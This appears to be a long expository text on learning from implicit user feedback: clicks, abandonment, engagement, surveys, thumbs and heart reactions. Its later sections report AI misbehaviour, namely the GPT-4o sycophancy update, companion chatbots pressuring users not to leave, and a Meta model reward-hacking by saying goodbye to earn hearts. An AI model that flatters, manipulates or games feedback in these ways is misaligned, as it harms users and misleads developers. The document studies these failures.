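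$$\frac{p}{q} - p^2$$

For B, the variance is 2.25. It would have been 0.25 if everyone had seen B. Weighting therefore makes the variance nine times as large, so a developer needs nine times as many page views for an equally precise estimate. If only 2% of people saw the result, each click would have a weight of 50 and the variance would be 99 times as large. A few stray clicks near the bottom of the page could then outweigh hundreds at the top. Weighting can't help with a result that nobody sees, because it gets no clicks.

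This can still be a good trade for a company with enough logged searches to average out the noise, but only if the propensities are right. If only 10% of people really saw the sixth position, the correct weight would be 10, and a weight of 5 would put B's appeal at half its true value, however many clicks the company logged. The company can estimate propensities by moving results between positions at random and measuring how their clicks change, but the users in that test get slightly worse pages.

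Weighting clicks by visibility alone also fails to correct for users' trust in the ranking. The Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often, so both would get nearly the same weight. But when the judges considered the two equally relevant, the first got 20 of the 24 clicks. Estimating the weights from randomly moved results accounts for some of this effect, because moving a result changes both how visible it is and how much users trust it.

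### Searches that end without a click

Many searches produce no clicks. A search is abandoned when the person neither clicks anything nor searches again. This can happen because the results page already answered the question. For example, someone who searches for tomorrow's weather and reads the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click. Search companies nevertheless long treated abandonment as a sign of failure.

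Users sometimes click nothing because the results page has already answered their search. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this good abandonment and estimated how common it was at Google. They took random samples of searches from autumn 2008 that users had not followed with any click or further search within 24 hours. For phones and PCs separately, they sampled 400 searches from the United States, 400 from Japan and 1,000 from China. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each search without a click.

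| Country | Abandoned phone searches a page could have answered | Abandoned PC searches a page could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These percentages include uncertain cases, and they count searches that a results page could have answered, whether or not it did. Li and colleagues also checked the pages Google had returned and found that 8% to 15% of all abandoned searches in each sample might have been answered on the page but were not. In the United States, that leaves roughly 40% to 47% of abandoned phone searches and 17% to 24% of abandoned PC searches with at least a possible answer on the page. A company that counted every abandoned phone search there as a failure could have been wrong nearly half the time.

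A search without a click meant different things on phones and PCs in 2008. Phone users had simpler questions, and they had a stronger reason not to click because web pages loaded slowly and displayed badly on phones. Among the American searches that the results page could have answered, 43% of those from phones were for local addresses or phone numbers, compared with 28% of those from PCs.

Li and colleagues had to guess what people wanted from the words they typed. One of the researchers, while watching a basketball game, searched for "iupui" to learn which university the letters stood for, found the name on the results page, and stopped without clicking. They would have classed this under their rules as a search for the university's website, which only a click could satisfy. They intended their figures as upper limits, but because of cases like this, the true share could be higher.

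A user's next action after not clicking is a much better sign of whether the search failed than the missing click alone. About 40% of searches in the second Cornell experiment got no click, and students often reworded the query instead. When they then clicked a result, Joachims and colleagues inferred that it was better than the top result of the earlier search. Judges who read the pages agreed with this inference 85.4% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (86.4%). Some of that accuracy comes from people getting better at searching, since the top result of a later query was better than the top result of an earlier one 69.4% of the time, regardless of clicks. Even so, when someone clicks nothing and then rewords the query, that is strong evidence that the first page of results failed.

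When a user doesn't try again, a search engine has to look for subtler evidence. By 2016, weather, flight and currency answers had become common on phone results pages. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) used a commercial search engine's logs to study how different kinds of answer affected behaviour and satisfaction. Several of the same researchers trained a model on how people touched and scrolled the screen. It identified good abandonment on phones with 75% accuracy, significantly better than with query and session data alone. If half of abandonments are good and errors are equally likely in both directions, the model provides about 0.19 bits of information about whether each abandonment was good.

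Previous studies had made such predictions only on data already collected. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) set out to include good abandonment in a search engine's measures of success. Without that change, a company that added a weather forecast to its results page would see clicks fall and might conclude that it had made the page worse.

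### When a chat goes quiet

A chat answer usually comes with no link to click and no other result to skip, so users often just leave, whether they are satisfied or have given up.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) started with a curated set of about 20,000 real conversations. Their method learns from follow-up messages, so they dropped the roughly 6,000 conversations that had only one prompt and one answer. They trained on the other 14,000, which contained about 50,000 answers with a follow-up.

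However, more than 6,000 answers were missing, and each of the remaining 14,000 conversations also ended with an answer that got no reply. In total, about 20,000 of 70,000 answers (29%) got no reply. If people tend to stop when they have what they need, these include a large share of the best answers, and a model trained only on follow-ups learns mostly from answers after which the user still needed something.

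Counting silence as approval would be a risky way to fix this. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are good. Each row below is an invented pattern of behaviour in which 29% of all answers end the conversation.

| Good answers that end the chat | Bad answers that end the chat | Final answers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 8% | 92% |
| 29% | 29% | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 48% |

Silence is a sign of success in the first case, uninformative in the second, and a sign of failure in the third. A log that records only when chats end looks the same in all three cases, so a larger log would not help distinguish them.

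To find the missing evidence, a chatbot company could check whether the same person asks the same question again within a day, perhaps in a new chat, since a reworded query was a reliable sign of failure in the search studies. It could log scrolling on phones, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat. It could also analyze different kinds of request separately. Silence after a question about the boiling point of ethanol probably means that the answer was satisfactory, but after the first draft of a wedding speech it could mean that the user is happily editing the draft elsewhere or has decided to write their own.

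None of this would reveal a mistake that the user believed, so silence can at best measure whether the answer seemed good enough at the time.

The company could also ask a random sample of people who have just stopped chatting whether they got what they needed. Fifty replies would easily distinguish a 92% success rate from a 48% one, so the survey would take little human effort even if the company repeated it for many kinds of request. Getting replies from a typical sample would be harder, because these people have already left.

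## Watch time and engagement in recommender systems and chatbots

A click shows that something looked worth opening. Video, music and social media services can also log how long people watch or listen, whether they reply or share, and whether they come back the next day. These actions are known as engagement. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees, learn mostly from engagement because nearly every user produces it without doing anything extra. But engagement doesn't always reflect what people value, since they sometimes spend an hour on something and then wish they hadn't.

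### Preference and confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for television shows from viewing logs, without any ratings. Viewing logs are ambiguous evidence of preference, because someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and someone whose television was showing it may have been asleep.

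Their solution was to turn each observation into a guess about the user's preference and a level of confidence in that guess. If $r_{ui}$ is the number of times user $u$ watched show $i$ in full, then

$$p_{ui} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ui} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{ui} = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui}$$

where $p_{ui}$ is the preference (yes or no), $c_{ui}$ is the confidence, and $\alpha$ sets how fast confidence grows. A value of 40 worked well for them.

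| What the log shows | Preference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the show ten times | 1 | 401 |
| Never watched it | 0 | 1 |

Training gives each user and each show a short list of numbers, $x_u$ and $y_i$, whose dot product predicts the preference. It adjusts these numbers to minimise the sum of $c_{ui}(p_{ui} - x_u^T y_i)^2$ over every pair of user and show, plus a penalty against overfitting. An error about the show someone watched ten times therefore counts 401 times as much as an equal error about the show they never watched.

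Confidence is different from strength of preference. A film that someone watched once gets a confidence of 41, and a series they watched 50 times gets 2,001, even if the film is their favourite. Repetition helps rule out accidents, such as falling asleep in front of the television, but it can't rule out a regular habit that has nothing to do with taste. If someone leaves the news on for the dog every morning, the system's confidence that they like the news rises every day.

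More plays don't always mean more liking, either. In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) analysed about 11 million plays and skips by 40,600 users of the music streaming service Deezer. They counted a track as a listen if it played for at least 30 seconds and as a skip otherwise. The chance of a listen rose until about the tenth play and then fell. Their explanation is that familiarity makes people like a song more until they get tired of it. Part of the rise may instead occur because people who dislike a song soon stop playing it and drop out of the later counts. This dropout can't explain the fall, since those who remain after 30 plays should be the keenest.

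People were also especially likely to replay a song about a day after they last heard it. Deezer's summary of the study attributes this to their being in the same situation again, such as commuting.

Sguerra and colleagues replaced the play count in Hu's formula with a sum that gives more weight to plays at points where people reliably listen. They measured what share of the new tracks users later played appeared in those users' top ten recommendations. On Deezer's data, the share rose from 2.39% to 2.47%. On data from another music site, Last.fm, a different version of the weights worked best, and the share rose from 3.43% to 3.51%. The gains are small, partly because users had played most tracks only once, which leaves no pattern to learn from. But the method requires no extra human time, because the information was already in the log.

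### An impulsive self and a reflective self

All these methods assume that people mostly choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions this with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who thinks the guest wants more will refill the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would move it out of reach.

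In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as the true preference. The user goes through a feed as follows:

1. The reflective self opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile.
2. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self and costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
3. After each item, there is a probability $1-q$ that the reflective self has had enough. Further items are then worth nothing to it, but still cost $W$.
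4. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user carries on automatically. The reflective self can leave only after an item that lacks this appeal.

The expected number of items in a session, $T$, and the expected benefit to the reflective self, $S$, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the overrun. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The table shows the results for $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

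| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

A company that sees only the average session length can't distinguish the second feed from the fourth, however many sessions it logs, even though the second gives the user twice the original benefit and the fourth gives none. If $p$ rises any further, the reflective self stops opening the app, and the session length drops from 20 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the feed with the most engagement always gives the user no benefit. This is true even if the company cares only about its users' happiness and uses engagement to measure it.

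In this model, if moreish content is also more valuable to the reflective self, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point and diverge only after that. The proof shows how badly engagement can mislead, but not how often it does so on real platforms.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter (now X) users in February 2023 about the tweets that its engagement-based ranking selected for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

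The researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed in random order. They said how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, indifferent or no). Many took part more than once, so the final data contain 1,730 surveys.

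The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations of participants' average answers for the chronological feed. The out-group is the political side the reader doesn't identify with.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
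| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility toward an opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected considerably angrier tweets than the chronological feed did. Participants wanted its selection slightly more overall, so these results don't show that people would be happier with a chronological feed. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. If time spent were a good measure of what people say they want, participants should have preferred the ranked feed by much more than 0.06.

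Collecting these answers took far more human effort than logging engagement. According to the 2023 preprint of the same study, each survey took about 30 minutes and paid $10, for a total of $17,300 for the surveys in the final data. Participants spent most of that time on questions about emotions and politics, so asking only whether they wanted to see each tweet would cost much less.

### Re-ranking by stated preference

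Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of roughly 20. Compared with Twitter's selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile.

The political improvement came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. The new feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward either side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. That rule adds the designer's view of what is good for public debate to the user's stated preference.

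A real platform would probably see smaller effects from the same change. The researchers ranked tweets by answers that participants had already given, but a platform has to predict the answers for millions of posts that nobody has rated. However, half of the audit's pool came from the engagement-based ranking. A platform can choose from a much larger pool, and might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

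The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger than American Twitter users in a 2020 survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). It captured single moments, so it can't show how months of either feed would affect people, or how authors change what they write to suit the ranking. Judging 20 tweets in a survey also differs from ordinary use, in which people scroll past most tweets.

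A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some kinds of engagement are more misleading than others. The researchers collected feeds from 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, and compared these with the values participants said they held. Posts from accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

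Likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did. For Democrats, the correlation was 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. People often reply to argue, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A ranking system could therefore learn that someone wants more of what they were objecting to. This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Only 149 participants provided usable engagement, totaling 961 actions. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so if that share applies to the usable actions, there were only about 65 replies.

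### Errors in what people say they want

Stated preferences can also be inaccurate. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do (revealed preference) over what they say (stated preference), because people don't have to act on what they say and may give the answer they think is expected. A Netflix viewer who gives a documentary five stars and then watches a comedy may be rating according to the tastes they would like to have.

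The wording of a question also changes the answer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including people from seven large platforms. Several had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, few users choose below 4. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it hardly separates good posts from excellent ones, so YouTube once used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between.

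People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy, and the Twitter participants had to predict what they would want to see in future. If Deezer's users really do come to like a song more over ten plays, many of them would underestimate how much they will like it if asked after the first. Their listening logs would then be a better guide to what they enjoy than their answers.

A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it tends to get. Cunningham and colleagues mention claims by former Facebook employees that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the question reflected the company's aims, which may have been worthwhile, as well as its users' preferences.

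### Surveys added to behaviour

Surveys and engagement logs have different weaknesses, so platforms combine them. A few very active users produce most of the engagement, but a platform can avoid this skew by surveying a random sample of users. Surveys cover only a tiny fraction of posts, so platforms train a model to predict how each user would answer, partly from their engagement, and add the prediction to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this.

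These predictions are weak, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real survey answers. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, each prediction would provide about 0.03 bits of information about the answer, roughly as much as mouse and gaze traces provided about a choice between two chatbot responses. A platform can't survey every user about every post, but it can predict the answer in each case.

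There is fair evidence that engagement works better with other signals than alone, at least for keeping users. It often takes months to appear, as two tests of quality scores show:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
- Facebook removed several quality measures, such as its clickbait score, from some users' feeds. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than others after two years.

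A company that ran either test for only a few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this, but there are public results on other benefits. In a 15-day test in 2020, for example, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

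When Facebook and Instagram replaced engagement ranking with a mostly chronological feed for some users in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. There are other ways to reduce the harm. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that limited the influence of extreme users. The feed cut exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Ranking by surveys alone is largely untested at scale, so the main argument for combining surveys with engagement is that surveys have low coverage.

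### Chatbots that learn from conversation length

Chatbots can learn from engagement too. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research did this for an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is small by today's standards. It generated four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model selected the one the user saw.

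Instead of paying labelers, the company tested three labels from ordinary use:

- **Continuation:** a reply was good if the user went on to send more messages.
- **No retry:** a reply was good if the user didn't press the button for a new version.
- **Stars:** a reply was good if the user gave it at least a certain number of stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of replies.

The stars taught the model little. Users gave the top score 84% of the time, so a rating could hold at most 0.8 bits, compared with 2 bits if they had used all four scores equally. A reward model that predicted top scores lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. (Asking for approval can also teach a chatbot to flatter.)

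Irvine and colleagues tested the other two labels on new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has an error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two labels could be partly due to chance, but it fits Kleinberg's model, in which a longer session can be worth less to the user. A retry is also a complaint about one reply, whereas a conversation can continue or stop for many reasons. For example, adding a one-second delay to every reply shortened conversations by 3%, although the replies were no worse.

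Retention is slow to measure and requires many users. Each test needed groups of at least 10,000 new users who stayed with the same version of the chatbot for a month, while the continuation label was available for every reply within minutes. Chai's approach suggests a way to use both signals, by training on a label that is quick to collect and using retention to decide which of these labels to trust.

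### Goodbyes in companion apps

The continuation label is flawed because it ignores why a conversation continues or ends. If a user says goodnight, a chatbot reply that wishes them a good night counts as a failure because the conversation ends, while one that makes them feel guilty about leaving counts as a success if they stay to explain.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) audited companion apps and found that some replied to users' goodbyes by pressuring them to stay, with messages such as "I exist solely for you." In controlled chats with adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. In that situation, a longer conversation is evidence that the user wanted to leave but couldn't do so comfortably.

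The study documents the apps' behaviour but not how their developers trained them. The same replies could come from a character's instructions or from imitating fiction. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, hypothesise that badly chosen training objectives are one cause of harmful behaviour in companions. Chai's paper remains the clearest account of a company using conversation length as a training target.

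More evidence suggests that engagement is a commercial goal. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) found that companion chatbots encourage users to keep engaging and that platforms are developing ways to make money from this, such as limits on dialogue. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes chatbots that appeal to "the love that we shared" to keep people talking. It recommends that companies monitor time spent and flag users whose use is escalating. Companies would then treat session length as a warning sign rather than a measure of success.

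Even retention may be misleading for these apps. In Kleinberg's model it is a useful check on session length, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their model omits a central feature of addiction, that past use changes how someone feels with and without the product. *Frictionless Love* (2026) found that companions provide support and intimacy, but that some of the harms users reported, including damage to their other relationships, resemble signs of behavioural addiction. Retention figures don't distinguish people who return every day because the app has become hard to give up from people who return because it helps.

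No one yet knows how common the first kind of user is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for studies that follow people over time and separate the effects of chatbots from the circumstances that led people to use them. A company could start by asking returning users, a day or more after a conversation, whether they are glad they had it.

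## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. Pressing one takes about a second, and the developer doesn't have to guess whether a long conversation means the user was happy or stuck. But people can approve of an answer that serves them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and the company believes training on this feedback contributed to the problem.

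### The update and its reversal

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

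By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better memory of past conversations, and an additional reinforcement learning reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

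Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, and report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause: training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is unknown. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it already used thumbs data to shape its models, so the April update may have used the data in a new way rather than for the first time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that this includes the March version to which the company returned, and a reward added in April can't explain flattery in March. Training the same update with and without the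 new reward would show how much it contributed, but neither OpenAI nor the New York Times describes such a test.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Its offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, found no problems, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

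The A/B test offered little protection because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which all depend on whether users like the model. If training has made a model more likable, all three measures can improve without its answers getting better.

People liked the update in the test but complained about it after the release. One likely reason is that they were partly different people, since the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Another is that users rate one answer at a time, and such ratings can't easily reveal that a model praises everything. A user may welcome one compliment and notice only after several that every idea gets the same praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the example of a user who jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, which ChatGPT said had potential.

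### When agreement is cheaper than quality

If a user's approval of an answer equals its quality plus a bonus for agreeing with the user, training for approval raises whichever is easier to raise. It is easier to get a model to call a question brilliant than to make its legal advice more accurate.

In the following invented example, a fixed amount of training can raise quality $q$ by 1 point or agreement $a$ by 3 points. A reward learned from thumbs equals $q + a$. The developer's primary reward discourages flattery and equals $q - a/3$. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, training maximises

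$$R = (1-w)\left(q - \frac{a}{3}\right) + w\,(q + a)$$

Spending the training on quality adds 1 to the total, whatever the weight. Spending it on agreement adds $4w - 1$.

| Weight on thumbs | Gain from raising quality | Gain from raising agreement | What training raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.0 | Quality |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | Quality |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | Agreement |
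| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | Agreement |

Now suppose two teams each propose shifting 0.3 of the weight from the primary reward to approval. Training stays focused on quality with either change alone, but the two together bring the weight on approval to 0.6, and training switches to agreement. This would look like a success in an A/B test, because approval rises by 3 points instead of 1, even though quality doesn't improve. Real training has diminishing returns, so the switch would be less abrupt, but the example fits OpenAI's description of changes that looked good separately and produced flattery together.

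Collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings wouldn't help, because the extra approval that agreeable responses get is a systematic bias, which doesn't average out like random noise. These ratings are explicit feedback, so they also show that asking people directly doesn't guarantee unbiased information.

### Who presses the button

Few people press these buttons often. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had put online for research. About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they rated only about 4.5% of the bot's messages. Rates can be much lower at work. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant and found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns and in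 2% of conversations. They attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt what they are doing.

A response rate of 0.6% would still give a fair average if the people who responded, and the moments when they did, were typical. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, by Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), tested this for music by asking 5,400 listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, how often they rated songs, depending on how much they liked them.

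| Listener's opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Hate | 78% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Like | 73% |
| Love | 94% |

Each listener then rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for the songs listeners had chosen to rate themselves. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both by choice and in the survey, and the two ratings agreed well, so people weren't simply stricter in the survey. The two sets contained different songs, partly because LaunchCast had learned to play people what they liked.

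Statisticians call such ratings "not missing at random" because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. An ordinary recommender treats the missing ratings as if they resembled the ones it has. Marlin and colleagues found that adding even a simple model of which ratings go missing could significantly improve predictions for the random songs.

A chatbot developer who ignores unrated answers could choose the wrong model. In an invented example, two versions of a model each give 10,000 answers. Delighted users press thumbs-up 4% of the time and satisfied users 0.5% of the time. Annoyed users press thumbs-down 2% of the time.

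| | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Delighted users | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Annoyed users | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 115 | 175 |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 60 |
| Thumbs-up minus thumbs-down | 95 | 115 |

The flattering version wins by 20 thumbs even though it annoys three times as many people. If everyone had pressed a button, the plain version would have won by 8,000 to 4,000. The plain version does have the higher percentage of positive thumbs here (85% against 74%), so the result also depends on how the developer combines the thumbs.

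Search companies can correct click data by estimating how likely people were to see each result. Thumbs data is harder to correct because the chance that a user presses a thumb depends on their opinion of the response, which is unknown when they don't press one. As with chats that users leave without comment, the developer would need to survey a random sample of users, including those who never press anything.

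### What each thumb reveals

OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The BlenderBot data support this, and suggest that a thumbs-up is much less informative. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and used the majority verdict.

| User's reaction to the bot's message | Messages that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
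| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers approved of about 49% of disliked messages when the reasons are weighted by how often users gave them. Compared with no reaction, a thumbs-up therefore raises the chance that a message is good by 7 percentage points, while a thumbs-down lowers it by about 34. A thumbs-up gives roughly 0.03 bits of information about the crowdworkers' verdict, and a thumbs-down gives roughly 0.4. The reason a user picks from the short menu adds more information, since "off topic" is a much worse sign than "other".

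Much of this difference arises because most messages were good, so praise was less surprising than a complaint. The crowdworkers also had not taken part in the conversations, and some of the disliked messages they approved of may have been useless to the person who asked. Thumbs-down ratings are also biased, since users may give one when the model tells them an unwelcome truth or rightly refuses a dangerous request.

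Xu and colleagues also compared the two sources as training data for a reward model. A model trained on about 94,000 thumbs from users matched crowdworkers' verdicts 80.7% of the time. A model trained on about 23,000 messages that crowdworkers had judged, which took about 69,000 individual judgements, matched them 88.8% of the time. Adding the users' thumbs to the crowdworkers' judgements, after filtering out unreliable users, raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers' data because the test consisted of their own verdicts. Still, the free thumbs added very little for a developer who already had the paid labels.

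### Training on "love" reactions

Meta has published the most detailed account of training a chatbot on such buttons. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these "love" reactions implicit feedback. A heart is closer to explicit feedback, since it expresses an opinion of the message, but people also use it as a friendly way to end a chat.

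They chose hearts partly because of their link with retention. Users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Someone who enjoys chatbots will probably both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

The method had three steps:

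1. The researchers collected a million messages, of which 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one.
2. They checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.
3. They trained new versions on three rewards at once, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts.

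They then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is solid, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase could be from about 1% to 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. At the higher weight, helpfulness fell by 16%, as scored by a reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

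The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and when hearts were given the higher weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's training on whether the conversation continued rewards the opposite fault, keeping people talking too long, so neither label measures whether the conversation ended at the right time.

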